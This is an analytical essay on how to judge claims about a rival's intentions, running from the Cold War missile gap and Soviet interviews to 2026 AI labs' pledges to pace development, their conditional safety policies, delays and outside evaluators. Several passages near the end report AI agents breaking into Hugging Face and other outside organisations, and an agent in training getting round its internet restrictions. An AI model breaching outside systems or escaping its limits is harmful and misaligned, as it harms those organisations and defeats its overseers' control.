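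Someone who reports on a rival may be wrong because she can't see what the rival is doing, because she assumes it thinks as she does, or because she reads an ambiguous act as hostile. She may also have a reason to exaggerate the danger or play it down. Historians can sometimes tell which of these happened when the rival's records and officials later become available.

### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviets would soon have far more of these missiles than the United States, and called the difference the "missile gap".

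In a joint forecast called a National Intelligence Estimate, American intelligence agencies judged in August 1958 that the Soviet Union had the technical and industrial capability to field 100 ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. In a late 1959 estimate, they instead forecast how many the Soviets would actually deploy, predicting 35 missiles on launchers by mid-1960 and 140 to 200 by mid-1961. The Air Force's intelligence chief predicted 50 by mid-1960, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare.

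By mid-1960 the Soviet Union had deployed four missiles, at Plesetsk, north of Moscow. The official forecast was about nine times too high and the Air Force's about twelve times. The forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high, as the Soviet Union still had only four. The R-7 missile was impractical as a weapon, so the Soviet Union waited for a better design before building a large force. Weapons and Warfare quotes the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's later admission that the R-7 was "only a symbolic counterthreat". American analysts had worried about how many missiles the Soviets could build and given too little weight to the possibility that they would choose to build only a few.

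Lack of access explains much of the error. A paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) admits that American intelligence did not know precisely how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had, and that the Soviets did all they could to hide the number. Gresham, writing for Warfare History Network, describes the CIA's early efforts as shots in the dark and adds that the armed services' opinions often took precedence over the agency's. In April 1960 a small group of analysts from the services and the intelligence agencies reported that they could find only one operational ICBM site in the Soviet Union. This contradicted the official estimate, but they could not rule out other sites because so much of Siberia remained unseen. The first successful spy satellite mission, in August 1960, reduced the uncertainty. According to Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, it took another mission in late 1961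 to prove definitively that Siberia held no hidden missile fields. By September 1961 the official estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 launchers.

Several people also had reasons to prefer a high estimate. The Air Force wanted more bombers and missiles, which a large Soviet force would have justified. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the missile gap in 1960, although the CIA's director had briefed him on the conflicting estimates that July, according to Military Wiki. Khrushchev, who wanted to frighten the Americans, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Kennedy and Khrushchev might have seemed to confirm each other's claims of a large Soviet missile force, but each had his own reason to make them.

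None of this proves that anybody lied. With so little to go on, an Air Force analyst could have sincerely believed the number that suited his service. The CIA's own accounts deserve the same caution. A talking paper in its 1968 file says the estimates contributed to the missile gap crisis but did not cause it. An internal history, CIA (1975), credits the late 1959 estimates with realistically forecasting when deployment would begin. The estimates may well have got the date right, but the agency was judging itself, and their numbers were still badly wrong.

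### What Soviet officials said afterwards

Satellite images showed how many launchers the Soviet Union had, but not what its leaders intended to do with them. Hines (1995), in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, explains that those intentions became easier to investigate when the Cold War ended, because former Soviet officials could now give interviews, the United States declassified important estimates, and former American officials also agreed to talk. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, summarise a study in which Hines and colleagues at BDM, a Pentagon contractor, compared the two sides' evidence.

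The study found that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how much fear of nuclear war restrained Soviet leaders. In 1968, a Soviet Defence Ministry study concluded that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. According to a general who was present at an exercise in 1972, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev trembled when someone asked him to push a button, and checked that it really was an exercise. Yet in the late 1970s the American historian Richard Pipes argued that the Soviets did not see nuclear war as mutual suicide and thought the better prepared country could win.

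Part of the error came from treating the number of Soviet missiles as a guide to intentions. Hines and colleagues found that the Soviet arms industry had enough influence to deliver more weapons than the armed forces requested. When some officials called for fewer missiles, industry leaders objected that cuts would cause unemployment. Some of the build-up that observers in Washington saw as preparation for war was therefore a way to keep factories busy.

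American officials also made the opposite mistake when they came to think the Soviets were unlikely to pre-empt, meaning strike first on seeing the United States prepare to attack. Soviet leaders kept this option until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. An American president who trusted the estimate might have put forces on alert during a crisis and provoked the attack he was trying to prevent.

Americans who suspected Moscow of seeking nuclear superiority were right, according to the men who had worked to achieve it. Those men said they had feared falling behind, so a suspicious American could have been right about the aim but wrong about the motive.

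The Soviets' distrust was also partly justified. Almost all of those interviewed had believed that the United States was preparing a first strike, partly because satellite photographs showed American missile silos grouped close together under thin cover. Such missiles would not survive an attack, so they seemed useful only for a first strike. Burr and Savranskaya point out that American war plans consistently included a pre-emptive option. The Soviets had therefore not imagined the danger, although a pre-emptive option is not a plan for an unprovoked attack.

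No one can put a number on how far the Americans misjudged Soviet aims, because aggressiveness has no unit of measurement. The interviews are also open to doubt, because the officials were recalling events from up to 25 years earlier and had reason to present themselves as defensive. The study's second volume lists 21 Soviet interviewees, but about a third of its pages of testimony come from one general, Adrian Danilevich. The generals who blamed the arms industry had long been at odds with it. One said that when an industry chief became defence minister, the armed forces had "been taken over by the enemy". Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not persuaded that industrialists had such a large role in setting force levels.

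### Assuming that others think alike

People who cannot observe a rival's intentions may judge them by their own. In 1977 the psychologists Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board, then asked them what share of other students would agree to do it. Those who agreed estimated 62 per cent, while those who refused estimated 33 per cent. Ross and colleagues called this the false consensus effect.

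The psychologist Robyn Dawes later objected that such estimates can be reasonable. Suppose a student has no idea what share of people would agree, and treats every share from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. Her own choice is then her only observation. By a standard result in probability, after observing s people agree out of n, her best estimate of the share who would agree is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

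This gives 2/3 if she agreed herself and 1/3 if she refused, both close to what the students said. Using oneself as evidence therefore makes sense for a typical member of the group who knows nothing else about it. An American executive judging a Chinese ministry does not belong to the group she is judging, and she should have better information than her own preferences.

It is uncertain how much misjudgement in foreign policy comes from projection. In a monograph on competition with China, Abbe (2026) finds an egocentric bias among American observers, while Chinese observers tend to perceive the other side as an adversary. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (2026), by Kertzer and colleagues, compares what American foreign policy professionals thought the public wanted with what the public said, using seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024 that covered 4,852 professionals and 13,687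 members of the public. The professionals thought the public was more isolationist than it was, mainly because they stereotyped ordinary Americans and, to a lesser extent, because they projected their own views. They could have checked that stereotype against opinion polls, but stereotypes of a foreign rival are harder to check.

A common remedy is to ask people to imagine the rival's point of view. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek tested this in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), a survey experiment on members of the public in China and the United States. In a security dilemma, as Yoder and Haynes define it, states that mean each other no harm end up in conflict through misplaced distrust. Respondents in both countries showed signs of seeing the other country's defensive actions as threatening without realising how their own country's actions looked from outside, and these signs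 were stronger among Chinese respondents. Encouraging people to take the other side's perspective changed the policies they preferred, often towards escalation. People who already believe the other country is hostile may attribute hostile intentions to it when they imagine its point of view.

Trying to understand others also doesn't ensure accuracy, as Landau-Wells (2024) showed in *Effort versus accuracy* with a survey experiment on 839 people in the United States. She asked a random half why they found either climate change or illegal immigration dangerous, in terms of nine kinds of harm, such as physical injury and financial loss. The other half estimated how people worried about one of these issues would answer. She compared their estimates with the real answers and with 500 sets of random ones.

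In one experiment, participants guessed the answers of people who considered an issue dangerous. Participants who shared that view did better than chance. Those who did not were less likely than random guessers to give an answer within the range of the real ones, though their wrong answers were closer to that range, apparently because they had tried but misunderstood the people they were thinking about. Sharing a view of the danger mattered more than sharing a political party, and thinking first about the other people's emotions did not help. Judging a foreign government should be harder, since the experiment concerned domestic issues and involved no enemy or deception. If the result extends to AI, an official who thinks that losing control of AI is a fantasy will be poor at guessing whether a Chinese official fears it.

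### Reading ambiguous acts as hostile

In *Quick on the Draw* (2022), Kim reports a survey experiment on how Americans interpret another state's troop movements. Respondents saw mobilising a small part of an army as credible evidence of aggression, but did not see removing even a large part as conciliatory. This asymmetry makes it harder to reassure a rival. A lab that hires one lobbyist to fight a safety bill may convince its competitors that it is acting in bad faith, and delaying a model for months may not change their minds.

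People's existing beliefs also affect what they learn from a concession. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, ran two survey experiments on members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The people most likely to become more favourable were those who needed the least reassurance, so opinions polarised. Suspicious and trusting people should have moved closer together if everyone had read Iran's concession as the costly signal that accepting such limits is meant to be. The result fits Lin and Ralston's finding that news of Chinese debt relief did nothing to reassure American policymakers.

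The participants in these experiments were mostly ordinary citizens, who don't decide how to answer a rival, but that matters less than one might expect. In 2022 Kertzer combined 162 pairs of results from experiments on political elites and the public, and found that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions. Consulting colleagues doesn't reliably reduce bias. In three large experiments, also published in 2022, groups were as prone as individuals to biases that favour conflict, such as discounting an offer because an opponent made it. In a 2025 experiment, groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed it less when they received new information.

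*The Damocles Delusion* reports that people who see their own country as more powerful perceive more threat from others, based on surveys and American foreign policy documents from the Cold War. If the same holds for AI, the leading country or lab may be the most inclined to see its rivals as dangerous.

An organisation's instructions can have a similar effect. History News Network's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare* quotes a speech by the chairman of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, saying that its main objective from 1981 was "not to miss" American preparations for a nuclear strike. Officers with those orders had much more reason to report a doubtful sign than to dismiss it. Staff at a government office set up to detect Chinese breaches of an AI agreement could acquire the same habit.

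### What leaders and intelligence services look at

Knowing what kind of evidence an official's opinion of a rival is based on helps in judging that opinion. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), Yarhi-Milo studied British judgements of Nazi Germany before the Second World War and American judgements of the Soviet Union under Jimmy Carter and in Ronald Reagan's second term. She used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, along with interviews.

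Yarhi-Milo tested three explanations of how observers judge a rival's intentions. The first is that they look at its military strength. The second is that they look at actions that involve sacrifice or risk, such as invading a country or signing a binding treaty. Her own explanation, selective attention, is that leaders and intelligence services look at different things. She expected leaders to rely on their own theories and on vivid impressions, especially from meeting the other side's leaders. She expected intelligence services, which spend most of their effort tracking weapons, to rely on what they knew how to count.

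To tell these explanations apart, she checked whether opinions changed when the rival's strength or behaviour did, and what reasons people gave for the change. The evidence fitted selective attention best. In a *Princeton Alumni Weekly* Q&A, she discussed her finding that leaders rely heavily on personal meetings and often ignore their own experts. A president who returns from a summit confident in a rival may therefore have learned little that his intelligence service would accept. The service may be no better at judging the rival's aims, since counting missiles or data centres does not reveal them.

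All three of Yarhi-Milo's cases concern Western democracies judging undemocratic governments. She did not try to establish whether the observers were right, because that would have required knowing what the German and Soviet leaders really intended. In the German case, though, the outcome is well known. After meeting Adolf Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that he thought Hitler could be relied on to keep his word. Germany signed the Munich agreement that month and broke it the following March by occupying Prague. Both the observers who had distrusted Hitler and those who took his rearmament as a warning were right.

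The missile gap and Munich are famous because the errors were large, so they can't show how often distrust is right. They do disprove the claims that fear of a rival is always inflated and that assuming the worst is always safe.

### Whether such reports are evidence

A statement about a rival is evidence to the extent that the speaker would have said something else if the facts had been different. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a rival state will refuse to slow down. A defence official who wants a larger budget then says that it will refuse. There was a 90 per cent chance he would say this if it were true and an 80 per cent chance if it were false. The listener should raise her estimate only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 per cent.

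The same warning might instead come from a diplomat who has spent years promoting an agreement with that state. If there were a 60 per cent chance that she would give the warning if it were true, and a 10 per cent chance if it were false, the estimate should rise to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or 86 per cent. These probabilities are invented, but they show why a statement against the speaker's interest deserves more weight.

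The official's statement may still be good evidence about the official. If he sincerely sees a 20 per cent chance that the rival will hold back, and his government needs to be two-thirds confident, he will advise against restraint whether or not he is right. If he doesn't believe what he says, he has still shown what he wants his listeners to support. In both cases the statement predicts less cooperation from his own side. It may also reduce cooperation from the rival, who can hear it and conclude that the official's government is about to defect.

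Sincere and insincere warnings call for different responses. Inspections might change the mind of an official who really fears that a rival will cheat, but they would not satisfy one who wants the budget whether or not the rival would cheat. A negotiator can get some idea of whether a warning is sincere by asking what evidence would make the official support an agreement. If the official names a test, such as foreign inspectors in a particular data centre, and keeps to it once the rival accepts it, he probably meant what he said.

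### A checklist

Someone who hears a claim about a rival's intentions can ask five questions.

1. What could the speaker have seen? Reading a rival's internal orders is better access than meeting its leader, and both are better than reading the news.
2. What does the speaker gain if the audience believes the claim? This includes money, votes, weaker regulation, and an excuse for something the speaker wanted to do anyway.
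3. How accurate were the speaker's earlier claims? Only claims with a date and a checkable result count. Confidence is no substitute, as Friedman's study of national security officials showed.
4. Do the speaker's private statements and actions agree with the public claim? Day suggests that a historian could compare Kennedy's speeches before and after his intelligence briefing to see whether he toned down the missile gap.
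5. What would the speaker have said if the opposite were true? If the answer is "the same thing", the claim says almost nothing about the rival.

### "Why would China wait?"

In July 2026, the lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow AI development. The economist Christian Catalini replied, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

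The claim needs to be more exact before anyone can judge it. "China" could mean its government, its army or any one of its AI companies, and these may want different things. "Wait" doesn't specify how long. The question also assumes that American labs would slow down alone, while the letter proposed an international effort and did not call for a slowdown yet. A testable version would give the chance that no Chinese company trains a model above a stated size for six months if American labs have stopped and the Chinese government can verify it. Another would give the chance of the same outcome if both governments have signed an agreement with inspections. Someone could reasonably put the first chance at 5 per cent and the second at 60 per cent.

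Catalini argued from Chinese leaders' incentives and did not claim to know their plans, so his argument depends on whether he is right about the game they are playing. It holds in a prisoner's dilemma played once, but it doesn't necessarily hold in an assurance game, which is how Katzke and Futerman describe the race between states that understand the danger. His argument is a good challenge to anyone proposing a pause, who has to show that Chinese leaders understand the danger, but it doesn't show that they don't.

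The Next Web mentions no stake that Catalini has in the answer, but other people who make the same argument do have one. A lab that wants to avoid regulation gains if legislators believe that any delay would hand the lead to China. The Trump administration had already argued that international AI governance would hold the United States back against China, and it could use this argument to defend that position.

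Past accuracy doesn't help here, because a question with no date can never turn out wrong. A listener could instead look for dated forecasts about Chinese AI policy by the same speaker. An outside economist may have made no private statements worth comparing. For a lab executive, it would help to know whether the company's internal plans treat Chinese competition as urgent, or whether the subject comes up mostly in front of legislators.

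The last question on the checklist is the most damaging to the argument that China would not wait if American labs paced themselves. An American sceptic would probably make this argument even if Chinese leaders were secretly willing to wait, because the sceptic could not see that willingness. A Chinese sceptic could make the same argument about the United States and quote the Trump administration in support. Because the argument works equally well with the countries swapped, it gives little information about either of them.

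Catalini's question is better evidence about the United States than about China. According to The Next Web, the letter's signatories themselves conceded that no company or country will slow down unilaterally. Supporters and critics of pacing therefore agreed on how American labs would behave without an agreement, and many of the signatories work at those labs. A forecaster should barely change her estimate of China's intentions because of Catalini's question, but she should take the question and the letter together as a sign that American labs won't slow down first.

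## Comparing what rival labs say of each other with what they do

If American labs won't slow down first, the next question is whether they would follow a rival that did. Several of their leaders said in 2026 that they would support slowing down together. By December the labs had also paused, delayed and cooperated often enough for an observer to compare those statements with their conduct.

### What cheap talk can tell a listener

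A promise to slow down if others do is usually cheap talk, meaning that the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from such statements when she knows what the speaker wants.

Suppose a lab privately knows how risky its new model is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and every value is equally likely. A regulator hears the lab's description and decides how strict to be, also from 0 to 1. She wants strictness to match the risk, while the lab wants it to be 0.1 lower. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the strictness she chooses and the strictness it wants. The lab can credibly say only whether the risk is below or above 0.7, because it would understate the risk if the regulator took finer descriptions at face value. She responds with strictness of 0.35 if the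 lab says below and 0.85 if it says above, the midpoints of the two ranges. The cutoff is 0.7 because a lab with that risk wants strictness of 0.6, which is equally far from both responses. Once the gap between the strictness each side wants reaches 0.25, the regulator learns nothing from what the lab says.

Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin proposed two tests for cheap talk in 1996. A statement is self-committing if the speaker would want to act on it once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. In the assurance game between two labs, "we will hold back" is self-committing, because a lab whose rival believes it and holds back gets 4 from restraint and 3 from releasing. But it isn't self-signalling, because a lab that secretly plans to release would make the same promise, since it gets 3 if its rival believes the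 promise and 2 otherwise.

A costly signal avoids this problem. In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished between sinking costs, which the sender incurs whatever happens next, and tying hands, which harms the sender only if it breaks its word. A lab sinks costs when it keeps a finished model off the market for three months. It ties its hands when it gives an outside evaluator the right to publish any breach. Kydd applied the idea to reassurance between states that distrust each other. He argued that a reassuring gesture has to be small enough that a well-meaning state would risk it, but large enough that a state planning to exploit the other would not.

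A forecaster can weigh a lab's promises, its actions and claims about a rival in the same way, by asking how much more likely each is if the lab in question intends to cooperate than if it doesn't. If she starts with even odds that a lab intends to cooperate, a long and expensive delay that is four times as likely from a cooperative lab raises her estimate to 80 per cent. If four chief executives praise the same essay on the same day, she should not count their praise as four separate pieces of evidence, because they are probably reacting to one another.

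### What the labs said

At Davos in January 2026, a Bloomberg journalist asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company in the world were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). His condition covered Chinese companies as well as American ones. He had refused to sign a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, objecting that only the signatories would stop and that nobody would monitor them.

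Hassabis also joined Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in a discussion at Davos that the World Economic Forum published. Amodei said that he too would prefer slower progress, but that it was very hard to reach an enforceable agreement with geopolitical adversaries. He said that if the United States stopped selling them chips, the competition would be between him and Hassabis. He was confident that the two of them could work it out, which is more trust than lab chiefs usually express in a named rival.

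Relations between Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman were worse. In February Altman called Anthropic's advertisements about ChatGPT "clearly dishonest". In March The Information reported that Amodei had described OpenAI's account of its Pentagon contract as "straight up lies" in a memo to staff. Amodei later apologised for the memo's tone.

In June Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the engineer's blog Tech Trenches, says Anthropic's offer at the time applied only if every rival did the same, and calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept".

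*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter asking for tools to slow development, followed on 28 July. Amodei signed it, as did Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. The number of signatories later reached 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

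The newsletter thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Elon Musk's lab, xAI, was conspicuously missing. It also reproduced an early count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn. About 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. These shares may reflect how the letter circulated as much as what people believed. Signing also carried little risk for employees at a lab that had endorsed the letter. The Next Web reported that, on the day of publication, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said his rivals' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

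Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

- Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Anthropic committed to this whatever others did.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. This requires the other labs and, for some forms of coordination, government support, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
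- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei added that democratic countries could slow down only by as much as American companies led Chinese ones. The replies to his essay all came within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Musk wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed with the need for pacing, and Hassabis said the essay pointed towards "the right path forward" but the details needed working through. Altman also promised to match the evaluators, and said OpenAI didn't have to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety (Los Angeles Times, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Three days later, Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns.

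These replies were weaker commitments than the headlines suggested, and only Altman committed to something an outsider could check. Musk soon added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

The exchange also shows why forecasting from insults is risky. By March, Altman and Amodei had quarrelled about advertising and a contract, but by September they had backed the same plan. Their quarrels were weak evidence about whether either would let evaluators in.

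### What a conditional pledge leaves out

Axios called the labs' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma", because AI may be safer if everyone slows down together but a lab that slows down alone risks losing. That description fits an assurance game equally well. A lab that knew its rivals had stopped would keep going in a prisoner's dilemma but would stop too in an assurance game.

A lab that says "we would pause if everyone did" is claiming that it prefers a mutual pause (R) to racing ahead while others pause (T), which would make the game an assurance game. The claim is hard to test because the labs have never all paused at once. A lab that would exploit a pause would say the same thing, and could expect never to have to prove it.

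Amodei's position is less clear than his calls for coordination suggest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and partly because AI has great benefits. Only the first reason would disappear if everybody paused. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. If he wouldn't, he is offering to coordinate only on slowing AI development.

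### The conditions in the labs' own policies

Labs also put conditions on restraint in their safety policies. These policies are better evidence than interviews because staff are supposed to follow them. Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

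OpenAI attached a different condition to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI has since said it will rewrite its safety rules, so the condition may not last.

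Under both policies, a company acts like a player in an assurance game, holding back only while others do or while waiting is safe. But both companies could follow their published policies and still produce the downward spiral that Askell and colleagues feared. Suppose Anthropic loses its lead and releases a risky model with weak safeguards. OpenAI could then relax its own safeguards, which would give Anthropic another reason not to wait.

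### Cooperation that did not slow anyone down

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models, with some external safeguards switched off, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy.

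Each lab showed behavioural trust by giving a competitor the chance to embarrass it. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing OpenAI's staff of breaking the terms of service, but said that access for safety testing would continue. The two companies cooperated on one narrow task while openly disputing a separate matter. The exercise covered models already on sale, so neither company had to delay a launch or lose revenue from one.

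Members of the Frontier Model Forum went a little further in March 2025, when they agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. They exchange it privately, so outsiders can't tell how often they share or whether anyone holds back. A lab also gains from learning about attacks that might reach it next. For both reasons, the agreement is little evidence of whether the members would make a sacrifice for one another.

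### Pauses after accidents, and delays without one

OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026, each time because of a problem with its own systems. In July it discovered that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. It then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September an agent in training got round restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI responded by pausing all other training, evaluation and use involving tools for its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it in internal tests.

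Anthropic reacted similarly after its models breached three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. In August it halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

All these pauses had downsides for the companies, and a lab with no concern for safety might have carried on. But a company whose software has just attacked strangers may also pause because it is worried about lawyers, customers and regulators. None of these pauses depended on whether a rival paused too, so they aren't evidence of how either lab would respond if its rival held back.

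Anthropic's delay in November is more informative. The company moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted this (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. It also moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, and was moving over 100 more, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

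Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin. Anthropic kept releasing products too, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. These are good reasons to discount Amodei's essay. But Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus on 26 October, and Tech Trenches concedes that a false statement there carries legal risk. That risk makes the prospectus a more credible signal than the essay, an example of what Fearon calls tying hands.

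An earlier delay probably set Anthropic back more. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. If so, a lab can slow down alone for as long as its lead lasts, as Anthropic's February policy would lead one to expect. Both delays suggest that the company will accept some loss for safety, and neither required it to trust anyone.

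Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period, during which it will not use a newly trained frontier model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the offer hopelessly small (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). If six more generations of Claude would take the company to a dangerous level of capability, as he supposes, the rule would add 84 days in total, compared with 360 to 540 under Amodei's proposed law. By Kydd's standard, two weeks is a weak signal, since a lab with no intention of cooperating could accept it too.

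No rival had publicly matched these delays by early December. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November, but it is a partisan repost and so a weak source. On 30 November OpenAI asked every frontier lab to commit to never building superintelligence if the alternative was losing control of it. Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI gave no threshold, timeline or means of enforcement.

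### Are the evaluators in place?

The evaluator pledges are the easiest of the September promises to score. Amodei's text has four parts: the evaluators have ongoing access, their access is similar to an employee's, they check whether the lab follows its own safety commitments, and they examine training as well as finished models.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that a team from METR had begun work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can black out narrowly defined passages, and METR may object publicly.

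Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs approval to publish. Accenture, the first evaluator that Anthropic named, already ran a joint business group with the company, and Anthropic pays for its evaluation work (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business at a lab should evaluate it. Even the best arrangement, METR's, has limits. In METR's first report since the pledge, on 5 November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to Tech Trenches.

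On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They receive what OpenAI calls "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

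Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve the teams' members and choose which staff they talk to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI itself acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

In October OpenAI had also fired three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs may tell evaluators less.

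On these four items, Anthropic has largely kept its promise through METR, though the redactions leave some doubt. The item on training is the only one OpenAI clearly meets. Altman set no deadline, and OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, so it is fairer to call his promise not yet kept than broken. Both companies had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. METR now works inside both, so each lab has to trust it not to carry secrets to the other, which may be harder than trusting its judgement.

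The table puts the main statements beside what followed, up to early December 2026.

| Statement | Condition | Cost to the speaker | Later act | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, January: would advocate a pause | Every other big AI company is willing | None | No general pause | Untested |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, July: endorse tools for slowing down | An international effort with US support | Very low | No such tools yet | Untested |
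| Amodei, September: embedded evaluators at Anthropic | None | Moderate: outsiders see secrets and may publish | METR started in October | Largely kept |
| Altman, September: the same at OpenAI | None | Moderate if kept in full | Four limited assessments agreed in November | Not yet kept |
| Amodei, September: common limits on pace | Other labs, some government help and a lead over China | None until the conditions are met | No agreement on limits; Anthropic delayed training alone | Pledge untested; delay goes beyond it |
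| Musk, September: "Dario is right" | None given | None | Said research was unlikely to slow | Too vague to score |
| Anthropic, November: 14-day wait | None | Low | No published check | Unknown |

Only the promises that didn't depend on rivals can be scored. Nothing the labs said they would do together has been tested, so the record can't yet show whether trust between lab leaders predicts restraint.

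### Sincere or self-serving

Supporters of the calls for a slowdown see a coordination problem that companies can't solve alone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Robert O'Callahan, an engineer who signed the July letter, says the other signers he knows are all sincere (O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*). That is believable, but those signers don't decide what their employers do.

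Critics think the companies are protecting themselves. Former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote of the July signatories, "They could just stop." Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller lab Cohere, objects to a few powerful companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei's second essay.

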